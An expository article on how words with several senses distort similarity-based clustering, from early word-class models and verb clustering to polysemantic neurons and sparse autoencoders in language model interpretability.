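# Words with several senses and the discovery of concepts in neural network activations

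## Words with several senses and grouping by similarity

For decades, computational linguists have written programs that group words according to how people use them. Given enough text, such a program can group *lender* with *creditor* and *shore* with *beach* without a dictionary. The word *bank* is harder to place because it can mean a financial institution or the ground beside a river. If a program treats *bank* as one item, some of its uses will resemble those of *lender* and others those of *shore*. If the program groups *bank* only with *lender*, the grouping leaves out the river meaning. If it groups *bank* with both, words about money and words about rivers may end up in a single group.

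Researchers who study neural networks now face a similar problem. They collect the numbers that a network computes while it processes text, group them by similarity, and hope that each group or recurring pattern corresponds to a concept. If a network processes *bank* in one sentence about loans and another about rivers, it produces two sets of numbers. It is not obvious whether those sets belong in the same group, or what a researcher should conclude if they do.

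### Senses and occurrences

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook of computational linguistics, defines a word sense as "a discrete representation of one aspect of the meaning of a word". For example, *mouse* has one sense for the rodent and another for the device that moves a cursor. WordNet, a large online database of English word senses, lists eight senses for the noun *bass*, some related to music and others to fish. It lists more than thirty for *get*, as Smith (2019) points out in *Contextual Word Representations*.

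One test for whether two uses of a word have different senses is to use the word once for both. An airline can serve breakfast and it can serve Philadelphia, but "Does Air France serve breakfast and Philadelphia?" sounds wrong. Jurafsky and Martin take this oddness as evidence that *serve* has two senses, since no single meaning fits both objects.

Some senses of a word are closely related and others are unrelated. Emerson (2020), in *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*, uses *school* as an example. A school can be an institution or the building that houses it, and these senses are related, but a school of fish is unrelated to either. Linguists call a word form with unrelated senses a homonym, and the standard example is *bank*, with its money and river senses. But *bank* also has related senses, since in "the bank is on the corner" it means a building. *School*, *hospital* and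 *university* follow the same pattern. Mixing unrelated senses does more damage to a cluster than mixing related ones, because a cluster of financial institutions and their buildings is still recognisably about banking, while a cluster of lenders and riversides has no particular topic.

Some linguists reserve "polysemy" for related senses and use "homonymy" for unrelated ones. But Jurafsky and Martin use "polysemy" for any ambiguity of sense, so in their usage any word form with more than one sense is polysemous, including *mouse* and *bank*.

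It is also unclear whether senses come in countable units. Smith asks whether *blood bank* uses the financial sense of *bank* or a third one, and there is no agreed procedure for deciding. Emerson quotes the lexicographer Sue Atkins, who spent a career dividing words into senses, as saying "I don't believe in word senses". Emerson objects that the uses of a word vary, and that people could divide the same uses into senses in many ways. Any method meant to recover a word's senses therefore has to match a list that depends partly on the dictionary-maker's judgement.

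A further distinction is between a word and its uses. "She left the bank and walked along the bank" contains nine words but only seven different ones, because *the* and *bank* each appear twice. A word type is the word as a dictionary entry, and an occurrence is one use of it in a text. (Smith, like most linguists, calls an occurrence a "token", but in work on language models that term also covers the pieces, often smaller than a word, that software cuts a text into before the model processes it.) The type *bank* has several senses, but an occurrence of it normally has only one, which the surrounding words usually make clear. Smith illustrates this with *gin*, which can be a drink, a trap, a machine for cleaning cotton or a card game. Nobody can name a good substitute for the type *gin*, but most people could suggest vodka for its occurrence in "two parts gin to one part vermouth".

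### From neighbouring words to vectors

To group words by similarity, a program needs a way to measure it. The usual starting point is the idea that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth formulated this idea, called the distributional hypothesis, in the 1950s. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it in the embeddings chapter of a 2025 draft of their textbook, with a reader who has never seen the word *ongchoi*. The reader comes across sentences that describe ongchoi as sautéed with garlic, served over rice and having leaves that go with salty sauces. *Spinach* and *chard* occur in similar contexts, so the reader can correctly guess that ongchoi is a leafy green.

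A program can do something similar by counting. It takes a large collection of text, goes to every occurrence of a word, and tallies the words that appear within a fixed distance, say four words to the left and four to the right. The tallies form a row of numbers, with one position for each possible neighbour. Such a list of numbers is a vector, and each position in it is a dimension. A realistic vector has tens of thousands of dimensions, nearly all of them zero, because most words never appear near most other words. Jurafsky and Martin show a small corner of such a table, with counts from Wikipedia:

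| | near *pie* | near *data* | near *computer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cherry* | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| *digital* | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| *information* | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

The rows for *digital* and *information* plainly resemble each other, even though the counts for *information* are about twice as large. Cosine similarity is a measure that picks up the resemblance and ignores the difference in size. For two vectors v and w it is

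cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The numerator is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two numbers in each dimension and adding up the results. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Without dividing by the lengths, common words would look similar to everything, since they have large counts everywhere. The result is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they share no neighbours. It can go down to −1 for vectors with negative entries, which raw counts never have.

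For *cherry* and *information*, the dot product is 442×5 + 8×3,982 + 2×3,325, or 40,716. The vectors' lengths are about 442 and 5,188, and dividing the dot product by the product of these lengths gives a cosine of 0.018. The same calculation for *digital* and *information* gives 0.996. On these three dimensions, *digital* and *information* are close together and *cherry* is far from both.

Each word type has one row. Every occurrence of *bank* adds to the counts of neighbouring words in the same row, so that row contains counts for *loan* and *deposit* as well as *river* and *muddy*, and the finished vector doesn't show which counts came from which sentences.

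### Hard and soft clustering

A clustering method takes a set of objects and a measure of how similar any two of them are, and groups similar objects together. Princeton's *Clustering*, a set of lecture slides, describes the goal in roughly this way. It also raises the questions of what "similar" should mean and what makes a grouping good, which have no general answer. Nobody supplies the categories in advance, so a researcher usually looks at the groups afterwards and decides what, if anything, to call them.

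In *k*-means, a well-known clustering method, the researcher picks a number of clusters, *k*, and the program places that many centres among the vectors, often at random. The program then assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. Other methods build a hierarchy, with small clusters inside larger ones.

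*K*-means is a hard clustering method, which means it assigns each item to exactly one cluster. Soft clustering allows an item to belong to several. Stanford's *Flat clustering*, a chapter on grouping documents for search, describes soft assignment as dividing each document in fractions over all the clusters. For example, a document about Chinese cars might belong half to a cluster about China and half to one about automobiles. A hard method would assign the document to only one of these clusters, losing the other topic.

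A soft method might similarly place a word such as *bank* 0.7 in a finance cluster and 0.3 in a river cluster. The fractions have to add up to one, so a bigger share for one sense leaves less for the others. Such shares suit a document with mixed contents better than a word, because *bank* fully has both meanings. People therefore also use "soft clustering" for methods that let an item be a full member of more than one group.

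How much harm hard clustering does depends on whether it groups word types or occurrences. A word type such as *bank* can go in only one cluster, so one of its senses will be grouped with unrelated words. If the method groups occurrences instead, uses of *bank* for a lender and for the side of a river are separate items, and each can go in a single cluster without losing anything. This requires a vector for every occurrence, which language models supply.

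### Layers, neurons and activations

A language model is a neural network trained to predict words in text. It takes in text as a series of positions, each holding a word or part of a word, and starts by looking up a stored vector for each one. Two occurrences of *bank* get the same stored vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises the vector at every position, partly by drawing in information from other positions. BERT, an early and much-studied model, has 12 layers and a vector of 768 numbers for each position, according to the chapter on such models by Jurafsky and Martin. A neuron is a single unit within a layer, and it produces one number for each position. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one position; a neuron's activation is its single number there. An activation therefore belongs to one occurrence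 of a word. After the first layers, *bank* in a sentence about loans and *bank* in a sentence about rivers have different vectors, because different words surround them. How much they differ depends partly on the model's design. In BERT, each position can draw on words to its left and right. Many other models, including those that generate text, work from left to right, so in "The bank was muddy" such a model computes its activation for *bank* without using *muddy*.

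### Polysemous words and polysemantic neurons

Interpretability researchers would like to find neurons that each stand for one thing, but often they do not. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an example from Dreyer and colleagues (2024), who found a neuron in ResNet50, an image classification network, that responded strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to only one thing monosemantic.

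In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) use "polysemous" for words with several meanings and "polysemantic" for activations in a model that serve several functions. Their running example of a polysemous word is *space*, which can mean outer space or a gap between teeth.

Either property can exist without the other. The lipstick neuron belongs to a network that classifies pictures, so an ambiguous word can't explain its behaviour. Conversely, a model could handle the polysemous word *bank* with two monosemantic neurons, one that responds only when the word concerns money and another only when it concerns rivers.

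*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines polysemantic neurons more exactly. A neuron is polysemantic if its activation is large for two distinct concepts and changing that activation affects what the model does in connection with both. A concept here is a distinct, reusable unit of information, recognisable across different contexts. The survey also uses *bank* as an example. It may take the rest of the sentence to tell which concept is present, but the concept of a financial institution stays much the same wherever it appears.

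Suppose a neuron responds to *bank* in every sentence, whatever the word means there. It looks polysemantic because it is active for two distinct concepts, financial institutions and riversides. But it may be responding only to the word form, which is itself a reusable piece of information that recurs across contexts, and in that case it responds to one thing. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) examines this ambiguity. Polysemantic neurons are commonly explained by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, and the usual measurements would count the *bank* neuron as a case of it. The neuron may instead be responding to the form the two senses share, at a point where the model has not yet resolved which sense applies.

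The usual way of looking for polysemantic neurons makes the mix-up more likely. The basic procedure, described in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), is to collect the texts that strongly activate a neuron, cluster the model's activations on those texts, and count the clusters. Several clusters suggest a polysemantic neuron, but a neuron that detects only the word *bank* could easily produce two, one of financial news and one of river scenes. Gurnee and colleagues add that clusters can share a meaning, a complication linguists will recognise from the case of *school*. A neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons yields several such clusters, and they call it "faceted" to distinguish it from one that responds to dice and poetry. They concede that the line is subjective for now, because nobody has said precisely what it takes for meanings to be shared.

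The confusion matters for sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to break activations down into monosemantic parts. A part that responds to every use of *space* might satisfy a researcher who wanted a detector for the word, but not one who wanted a detector for the concept of outer space. Researchers cannot tell which of these they have found by testing only sentences that use the word in one sense.

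## How an ambiguous word distorts a cluster in early word clustering

In the early 1990s, programs that clustered words usually put each word type in one cluster, based on a single profile pooled from all its occurrences. *Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language* (Brown, deSouza and colleagues, 1992) describes a well-known method of this kind, developed at IBM to predict the next word of a text. Such predictions help with speech recognition, machine translation and spelling correction.

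The simplest way to predict the next word is to count which words follow which, but most pairs of words never occur. The IBM sample had about 366 million words, with some 260,000 different ones, which allows about 68 billion possible pairs. Only 14.5 million of them occurred. Word classes can fill some of the gaps. *Thursday* and *Friday* appear next to much the same words, so a program that has put them in one class can treat *next Thursday* as likely even if its sample contains only *next Friday*.

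### One class for each word

The IBM method assigns every word to exactly one class. To predict the next word, the program first predicts its class from the class of the current word. It then chooses among the words in that class according to how common they are:

Pr(next word | current word) = Pr(next class | current class) × Pr(next word | next class)

Brown and colleagues show that the best classes for this purpose are those with the highest average mutual information between neighbours. Mutual information measures how much the class of one word reveals about the class of the next. For adjacent classes c₁ and c₂, the average is

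I = Σ Pr(c₁, c₂) × log [ Pr(c₁, c₂) / (Pr(c₁) × Pr(c₂)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of classes. The fraction is above 1 for classes that follow each other more often than chance would predict.

Brown and colleagues knew of no practical way to find the best division of words into classes, so their program builds one step by step. It starts with every word in its own class and repeatedly merges the two classes whose merger loses the least mutual information, until the desired number of classes remains. Then it moves words one at a time to whichever class gives the highest mutual information, and stops when no single move would increase it. This is too slow for large vocabularies, so for those the program starts with only the most frequent words, one to a class, and adds the others in order of frequency, merging two classes after each addition. In this way it sorted 260,741 words into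 1,000 classes.

Suppose such a program is clustering *plant*, *factory* and *shrub*, which occur 100 times each. *Factory* always follows an industrial word such as *assembly*, and *shrub* always follows a gardening word such as *flowering*. *Plant* follows industrial words 70 times and gardening words 30 times. If we count only the preceding word, merging *plant* with *factory* loses 0.11 bits of mutual information, while merging it with *shrub* loses 0.33, so the program merges *plant* with *factory*. From then on it treats the two as interchangeable apart from their overall frequency. After a gardening word it gives *factory* a probability of about 12 per cent, although *factory* never occurred there. The final round of moves can't repair this, because it can only move *plant* to another single class.

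Many of the classes from the real text look sensible. One contains the days of the week and another the months. A third consists of *that*, *tha* and *theat*. Brown and colleagues remark that *tha* and *theat* are English words, but that in their text each was usually a misspelling of *that*. A word's class depended on its most common use in the text, regardless of its proper meaning. They had doubts about some of the other classes. They thought it reasonable to treat *liberal* and *conservative* as differing only in frequency, but less reasonable to treat *little* and *prima*, or *Minister* and *mover*, that way.

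Such errors may be tolerable when the classes are used for prediction, but they matter more to someone who wants to read the classes as a list of concepts. The class model predicted slightly worse than the word-based model but needed only about a third of the storage, and combining the two gave slightly better predictions than either alone.

### The arithmetic of *plant*

Many other methods compare vectors by cosine, which makes the effect of a second sense easier to calculate. Suppose the vectors of words about factories all point along one unit vector, and those of words about flora along another, at right angles to the first because the two groups have no neighbours in common. If 70 per cent of the uses of *plant* concern factories and 30 per cent concern flora, its pooled vector is roughly 0.7 times the factory unit vector plus 0.3 times the flora one.

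The length of that vector is √(0.7² + 0.3²), or about 0.76. Its cosine with the factory direction is 0.7 / 0.76, or about 0.92, and its cosine with the flora direction is 0.3 / 0.76, or about 0.39. A program that assigns each word to its nearest cluster will put *plant* with *factory* and *refinery*, so the flora cluster will not contain it.

Other mixtures give these values:

| Factory share | Flora share | Cosine with factory | Cosine with flora |
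|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Cosine similarity mostly reflects a word's more common sense. A word that refers to flora in one use out of ten and to factories in the rest is almost indistinguishable from a word that refers only to factories.

With equal shares, *plant* is equally similar to both groups, so small chance differences in the text determine which cluster it joins. Half its neighbours are then outside that cluster. If the program instead treats a cosine of 0.71 as high enough to link two words, *plant* links the factory group to the flora group, even though the other words in the two groups share nothing. Real profiles are messier because words such as *the* and *of* occur near almost every word and raise the cosine between unrelated words.

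### How close one word can be to two others

There is a limit to how similar a word can be to two unrelated words at once. Suppose the vector *a* has cosine 0.9 with both *b* and *c*, and all three have length 1. Then *b* consists of 0.9 times *a* plus a remainder at right angles to *a*. Because *b* has length 1, the squared length of its remainder is 1 − 0.81, or 0.19. The same goes for *c*. The cosine between *b* and *c* is their dot product:

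b · c = 0.9 × 0.9 + (remainder of b) · (remainder of c)

The last term is smallest, at −0.19, when the two remainders point in opposite directions. So the cosine between *b* and *c* is at least 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62.

Whatever the words mean, *plant* cannot have a cosine of 0.9 with both *factory* and *flower* unless those two have a cosine of at least 0.62 with each other. When a program builds vectors by counting, the vectors for *factory* and *flower* hardly depend on *plant*, so *plant* ends up at a middling distance from one or both. A program that learns its vectors by training, as with neural word embeddings, might also move *factory* and *flower* closer together.

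If the cosine is *s* instead of 0.9, the lower bound is 2s² − 1. The bound is zero when *s* is about 0.71, the value for the evenly split *plant* in the table. If a researcher links only words with a cosine above that value, no single word can connect two groups at right angles.

A chain of ambiguous words can still link two unrelated words. For example, three words could each be ambiguous between factories and flora, with factory shares of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The cosine is 0.92 between *factory* and the first word, 0.93 between the first and second, 0.93 between the second and third, and 0.92 between the third and *flower*. Every link is above 0.9, yet *factory* and *flower* have a cosine of zero. Few sets of words share the same two unrelated senses, so such chains are more likely where the senses are related, as with *school* and *hospital*, which can each mean an institution or a building.

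### Different kinds of damage

Any hard clustering of word types can lose a word's rarer senses, and this probably happened in some of the IBM classes. *Feet* is in a class with *miles*, *pounds* and *inches*, so it can't also be in the one with *head*, *hands* and *eyes*. In another experiment, Brown and colleagues built classes from words that occurred near each other but not side by side. *Suit* was in a class with *tie* and *jacket*, so it was missing from the class that contained *attorney*, *trial* and *court*.

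This loss is especially likely with *K*-means and with average-link clustering, a hierarchical method that merges the two clusters whose members are most similar on average. Both compare a word with a whole cluster, so the dominant sense of *plant* easily outweighs any other, and the finished clusters show no sign of a second sense.

An ambiguous word can also join two unrelated groups. Single-link clustering is the most vulnerable to this because it measures the similarity of two clusters by their most similar pair of members alone. For example, a data set might contain five factory words, five flora words and *plant*, split evenly between the two senses. Once *plant* has joined the factory words, the single-link similarity between that cluster and the flora words is 0.71, entirely because of *plant*. If the researcher's cut-off is 0.7, all eleven words become one cluster. Average-link clustering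 averages all 30 pairs between the two clusters, 25 of which have a cosine of zero, so the similarity is only 0.12. The groups stay separate, but *plant* is left out of one of them. *K*-means also keeps them separate, unless the researcher has asked for too few clusters.

One of the randomly chosen IBM classes has *force*, *ethic*, *stoppage*, *conditioner* and *waybill* among its ten most frequent members. *Ethic* and *stoppage* often follow *work*, while *conditioner* and *waybill* often follow *air*. *Force* follows both, and means a body of workers after *work* and a branch of the military after *air*. This ambiguity is a plausible reason why the class mixes the two groups, though Brown and colleagues don't discuss this class.

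Ambiguous words can distort graph-based methods, which treat words as points and link related ones, even more than single-link clustering. Dorow (2006), in *A Graph Model for Words and their Meanings*, linked nouns that occurred together in lists, such as "gravel, sand and rock". *Rock* was linked to two groups, one with *jazz*, *pop* and *soul* and another with *gravel*, *sand* and *mud*, which were unconnected without it. The bound on cosines does not apply here, because the links record that two words appeared in the same list. *Rock* can therefore be strongly linked to both *jazz* and *gravel* while those two have no link to each other. Dorow found that ambiguous words connected otherwise separate groups, and tried to divide the graph by finding such words and disabling them.

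A word can have this effect without having two clear senses. *Unsupervised Semantic Frame Induction using Triclustering* (2018) describes a graph of subject-verb-object triples. Triples are usually less ambiguous than single words, but common, vague ones such as "she, make, it" still connected many parts of the graph and made it hard to divide sensibly. Chinese Whispers, a hard clustering algorithm, did poorly on it.

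An ambiguous word can do a third kind of damage, mainly in *k*-means, by shifting the centre of its cluster. If *plant*, with its 70 per cent factory share, joins four unambiguous factory words, and all the vectors have length 1, the centre turns about 5 degrees towards flora. This small shift may move a word near the border into another cluster in the next round. In the IBM method, a class pools the counts of its members, so a frequent ambiguous word affects it more than a rare one.

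Finally, words may end up together only because they are ambiguous in the same way. Two words with the same two senses in the same proportions have a cosine of 1. If the two senses are equally common, each word has a cosine of only 0.71 with an unambiguous word for either sense. *Chicken*, *lamb* and *duck* can all mean an animal or its meat, so they might form a cluster apart from both *horse* and *beef*. A researcher might mistake this for a category of farm animals, although the words are grouped by their shared mixture of senses. Single-link and average-link clustering are prone to forming such clusters because they merge the most similar items first. *K*-means is also prone to it when there are enough clusters for one centre to settle on the mixture.

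### Clustering verbs with several senses

Verbs are a hard test for word clustering because many common ones have several senses. Korhonen, Krymolowski and Marx (2003) studied such verbs in *Clustering Polysemic Subcategorization Frame Distributions Semantically*. A subcategorization frame is a grammatical pattern in which a verb occurs, such as a verb with an object, or with an object and a prepositional phrase. Verbs with similar meanings tend to occur in similar patterns, so a program can use the frequencies of a verb's patterns as its profile.

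*A Step-wise Usage-based Method for Inducing Polysemy-aware Verb Classes* (Kawahara, Peterson and Palmer, 2014) reports the results of the test, which covered 110 verbs, 75 of them with more than one sense. The gold standard, or set of correct answers, came largely from the linguist Beth Levin's classification of English verbs, with additions from a second database and some new classes. It had 62 classes, and each verb belonged to 2.24 of them on average. *Stare* belonged to one class and *drop* to seven.

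Korhonen and colleagues used two clustering methods. The nearest-neighbour method groups verbs with those whose profiles are most similar. The Information Bottleneck method compresses the verbs into a small number of clusters while keeping as much information as possible about their grammatical patterns. It is a soft method, so *drop* could have belonged partly to several clusters. But most verbs fell into a single cluster, and Korhonen and colleagues then assigned every verb to just one. Kawahara and colleagues point out that each verb was a single data point, so even a soft method could not separate its uses.

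The clusters were scored by modified purity. Each cluster is matched to the gold-standard class that covers most of its verbs, and those verbs count as correct. The score is the share of all verbs that are correct, with any verb alone in its cluster counted as an error. The best result was 49 per cent when only a verb's predominant class counted as right, and 60 per cent when any of its classes did. The higher score is not evidence that the program had found the additional senses, because it still put each verb in only one cluster, and a verb with several right answers is easier to match.

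Kawahara and colleagues later used the same verbs in an experiment that roughly shows how much pooling a verb's uses worsens the clusters. Using about 20 billion words of web text, they clustered the verbs in two ways. The first merged all the uses of a verb into a single profile. The second divided each verb's uses into groups and then clustered the groups. They scored the results against the full gold standard with F1, which combines purity with inverse purity, a measure of how well the verbs in a gold-standard class stay together.

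| | Purity | Inverse purity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One profile per verb | 55 | 57 | 56 |
| Uses divided first | 66 | 77 | 71 |

The rise in inverse purity is unsurprising, since a verb with only one profile can't appear in a second class. The rise in purity suggests that the clusters also contained fewer words that didn't belong. But dividing the uses also produced about ten times as many clusters, and small clusters tend to be purer simply because they are small, so some of the gain may not come from separating senses. Kawahara and colleagues also reran the Information Bottleneck method with a different source of data, and it reached an F1 of about 55.

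Shared grammatical patterns, as well as ambiguity, could produce mixed clusters. Even after the division, one use of *need* and one use of *say* ended up in the same cluster despite their different meanings, because both took a subject and a clause.

According to Kawahara and colleagues, most studies of verb clustering up to 2013 assumed that each verb had a single meaning. *FrameEOL* (2025) instead groups individual uses of verbs by the type of situation they describe, and can divide each verb's uses first. About 30 per cent of the verbs in its English test sets, and 19 per cent in its Japanese ones, could describe more than one type of situation.

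### When the noise averages out

Arguably, ambiguous words do little harm to a cluster as a whole. Suppose 100 words are each 0.7 about factories and 0.3 about something else. If the something else is different for each word, and all these directions are at right angles, the centre of the cluster is only about 2.5 degrees from the factory direction, while *plant* by itself is 23 degrees from it. This is because the factory parts add up, while the other parts point in 100 different directions and mostly average out. Unambiguous members bring the centre closer still.

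The words in a cluster can also clarify each other's meanings for a reader. Resnik (1995) discusses the ten words that an algorithm by Hinrich Schütze found most similar to *burglar* in newspaper text, including *thief*, *robbing*, *lookout* and *crate*. Of the ten words, only *lookout* and *crate* have more than one noun sense in WordNet. The presence of *thief* and *burglars* makes it fairly obvious which sense of *lookout* is relevant, and Resnik wanted a program to identify that sense automatically.

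The argument depends on the extra senses being scattered. If all 100 words had flora as their second sense, the centre would be 23 degrees from the factory direction, and adding another thousand such words would not move it closer. This is a realistic problem when the senses are related. Every word in a cluster of *school*, *hospital* and *university* mixes the institution and building senses, so averaging does not remove the building sense. Scattered senses also average out less in small clusters. With five words instead of 100, each with a different second sense, the centre is still about 11 degrees from the factory direction.

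Frequent words tend to have more senses, as Fujii (1998) notes in *Corpus-Based Word Sense Disambiguation*. A method that gives frequent words more weight, as the IBM method does, therefore gives more weight to ambiguous words. Even in a cluster with many unambiguous members, most of the counts might come from a few frequent, ambiguous words.

Averaging also can't help methods that don't use it, such as single-link clustering, where a single pair of words can join two groups however many other members they have. In Dorow's graph, *rock* would connect music to minerals even if every other word had only one sense. Averaging doesn't help to place the ambiguous word itself either. With enough unambiguous members, the factory and flora clusters may both be easy to recognise, but *plant* will still be missing from one of them.

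## Splitting words into senses or letting them join several clusters

Between 1993 and 2017, computational linguists developed two kinds of methods to reduce the damage that ambiguous words do to clusters. One approach was to let a word belong to several clusters. The other was to divide a word's uses into senses, and sometimes then cluster the senses.

### Degrees of membership

Pereira, Tishby and Lee (1993), in *Distributional Clustering of English Words*, grouped nouns by the verbs that take them as direct objects. A noun's profile lists how often each verb occurs with it, as a proportion of all its uses as an object. Pereira and colleagues treated each profile as a blend of the profiles of a few clusters:

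p(v | n) ≈ Σ p(c | n) × p(v | c)

Here p(c | n) is the degree to which noun *n* belongs to cluster *c*, and p(v | c) is verb *v*'s share of the cluster's profile. The sum runs over all clusters, and a noun's memberships add up to 1. In such a model, *plant* could take verbs like *build* from a factory cluster and verbs like *water* from a flora cluster.

To measure how badly a cluster fits a noun, they used relative entropy:

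D(n, c) = Σ p(v | n) × log [ p(v | n) / p(v | c) ]

This is zero when the two profiles are identical. It grows when the noun often takes verbs that are rare in the cluster. The noun's membership then shrinks exponentially as the misfit grows:

p(c | n) = exp(−β × D(n, c)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the memberships add up to 1, and β controls how much the misfit matters. The program alternates between computing the memberships from the cluster profiles and recomputing each cluster profile as a weighted average of the nouns' profiles.

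The number of clusters comes from a procedure called deterministic annealing, which is based on the physics of cooling. When β is close to zero, misfit hardly matters, so every noun belongs equally to every cluster and there is effectively only one. The program then raises β slowly, keeping a copy of each cluster with a slightly altered profile. The cluster and its copy merge again while β is below a critical value, but move apart once β exceeds it, splitting the cluster in two. Repeated splits produce a hierarchy.

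In a small demonstration, Pereira and colleagues clustered the 64 most frequent objects of the verb *fire* in a year of Associated Press news. The first split separated weapons from people who lose their jobs, which brought out two senses of the verb even though the program was clustering nouns. The second split divided the weapons into projectiles and guns, though less sharply.

In their larger tests, Pereira and colleagues trained the model on about 757,000 verb-object pairs involving 1,000 common nouns and measured how well it predicted another 81,000 pairs. Its predictions improved until there were 206 clusters and then got worse, a sign that the later splits reflected accidents of the training text. These tests don't show whether a noun's cluster memberships correspond to its senses, and they noted that a comparison with human judgements might be worthwhile.

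One reason to doubt the correspondence is that memberships depend on β as well as on the word. Suppose *plant* has a misfit of 0.5 with the factory cluster and 1.0 with the flora cluster. Its memberships are 0.62 and 0.38 when β is 1, but 0.993 and 0.007 when β is 10 and the cluster profiles are unchanged. The program raises β to get more clusters, so a detailed clustering tends to be nearly hard. Korhonen and colleagues saw a similar effect when a soft method put most of their verbs in just one cluster each.

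### Removing what a cluster has already explained

*Discovering Word Senses from Text* (Pantel and Lin, 2002) avoids this competition between senses with an algorithm called Clustering By Committee, which lets a word join a second cluster without weakening its membership in the first. The algorithm describes each noun by the grammatical contexts in which it occurs, such as being the object of *sip*. It weights each context by how much more often the noun occurs there than chance would predict, and compares nouns by cosine similarity.

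The program first finds the ten words most similar to each noun and looks among them for a large, tight group to use as a candidate committee. It goes through the candidates from best to worst, accepting each one whose centre is not too similar to that of any committee already accepted. Then it searches again among the nouns that no committee covers. Each committee permanently sets the centre of one cluster, so an ambiguous word that joins later can't shift it.

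The program next assigns each noun to its most similar cluster. It deletes from the noun's profile every context the noun shares with that cluster, then compares what remains with the other clusters. It stops when every remaining cluster has a similarity below 0.18.

The deletion matters most for a word with a dominant sense. In the simplified arithmetic for *plant*, where 70 per cent of its uses were about factories, its cosine with the flora direction was 0.39. Removing the factory part leaves a vector that points exactly towards flora, so the cosine rises to 1. This would happen even if only one use in ten concerned flora, because cosine ignores length. With real profiles, the remainder is much noisier. In the newspaper text that Pantel and Lin used, *tree* was the only one of the 30 words most similar to *plant* that was unrelated to its factory sense. Their previous algorithm, which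 had no deletion step, found a cluster of shrubs and perennials, but *plant* had a very low similarity to it. With deletion, *plant* joined a cluster of factories and refineries with a similarity of 0.41 and a cluster of shrubs with a similarity of 0.20.

Pantel and Lin tested the algorithm on 13,403 nouns from 144 million words of news. They counted a cluster as a correct sense of a noun if the cluster's four most typical members were close enough in WordNet to one of the noun's senses. By this standard, 60.8 per cent of the assignments were correct. The algorithm found 50.8 per cent of the correct senses found by any of the tested algorithms, a total used because nobody knew the full list of senses in the text. Their previous algorithm scored 53.3 and 45.5 per cent on these two measures, and a version of *k*-means that allowed several clusters per word scored 48.0 and 44.2. The comparison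 does not isolate the effect of the deletion step, because the new algorithm also chose its cluster centres differently.

Some of the errors came from WordNet. When Pantel and Lin checked 168 senses by hand, they judged 72.0 per cent correct, while the automatic method accepted 63.1 per cent of the same sample. One cluster, containing *shamrock*, *dart*, *whirlpool*, *bass* and *hooker*, looked meaningless, but its typical contexts showed that these were mostly company names. *Concept Discovery from Text*, another paper by Lin and Pantel, presented the same algorithm as a way to discover concepts.

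### Communities that share words

Physicists who study networks met the same difficulty, since a person can belong to a family, a workplace and a club at once. *Uncovering the overlapping community structure of complex networks in nature and society* (Palla, Derényi and colleagues, 2005) introduced a method that lets groups overlap. One example was a network of 10,617 words, based on a survey that asked people which word another word brought to mind.

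The method starts from cliques, which are sets of *k* words that are all linked to one another. Two cliques are adjacent if they share all but one of their words, and a community consists of all the cliques that can be reached from one another through adjacent ones. If *k* is 2, a clique is a pair of linked words, and one ambiguous word is enough to join two groups. Palla and colleagues used cliques of four words, which are adjacent only if they share three. *Bright* can therefore belong to a community about light and another about colours without merging them.

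They compared this with two methods that allow no overlap. One cut the network into smaller and smaller pieces. It kept *bright* mostly with words about light and split up the colour community, putting *green* with the vegetables and *orange* with the fruits. The other built groups by merging, and at one point added *bright* by itself to a group of 890 other words.

Requiring three shared words prevents a single ambiguous word from merging two communities, but several words that are ambiguous in the same way can still merge them. Suppose *chicken*, *lamb* and *duck* are linked to each other, and all three are linked to both *horse* and *beef*. The three words then form one clique with *horse* and another with *beef*. Because these cliques share three words, animals and meats end up in one community. The result also depends on which links the researcher keeps. Palla and colleagues included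 progressively weaker links until the largest community was twice the size of the second largest. They meant this rule to find as many communities as possible without one absorbing the others. They illustrated the word communities with examples and did not score them against a list of senses.

### Grouping the occurrences of a word

Another approach is to go back to the sentences in which a word occurs, since a pooled vector does not show which uses belong to which sense. *Automatic Word Sense Discrimination* (Schütze, 1998) took one word at a time and grouped its occurrences.

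Schütze's program represents each occurrence of a word by adding together the pooled vectors of the nearby words, with more weight for words that are concentrated in few documents. Two occurrences then count as similar if the words around them tend to occur with similar words elsewhere. One legal use of *suit* may be near *judge* and another near *statute*, so the program can group them even if they have no neighbours in common. Some of the nearby words will be ambiguous too, but the sum mostly reflects the topic they share.

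In the version Schütze recommended, the program compresses the vectors from 2,000 dimensions to 100 and clusters the occurrences into a preset number of groups. The average of each group serves as a sense vector. The program then assigns each new occurrence to the sense with the nearest vector.

The training text was 17 months of *New York Times* news, about 60 million words, and the test text came from two other months. With two clusters per word, the program assigned 80.8 per cent of the occurrences of ten real words to the right sense. Always choosing each word's more common sense would have been right about 64 per cent of the time. The average hides large differences between words:

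| Word | Senses | Program | Always the more common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| *suit* | court case, clothes | 95% | 57% |
| *capital* | money, seat of government | 94% | 64% |
| *space* | room, outer space | 56% | 56% |
| *vessel* | ship, tube in the body | 65% | 69% |

The program used only the topic of the surrounding text. That works for *suit*, but *space* in the sense of room can occur in writing on almost any subject. Schütze proposed adding grammatical clues. For instance, *interest in* usually concerns attention, while *interest on* usually concerns money.

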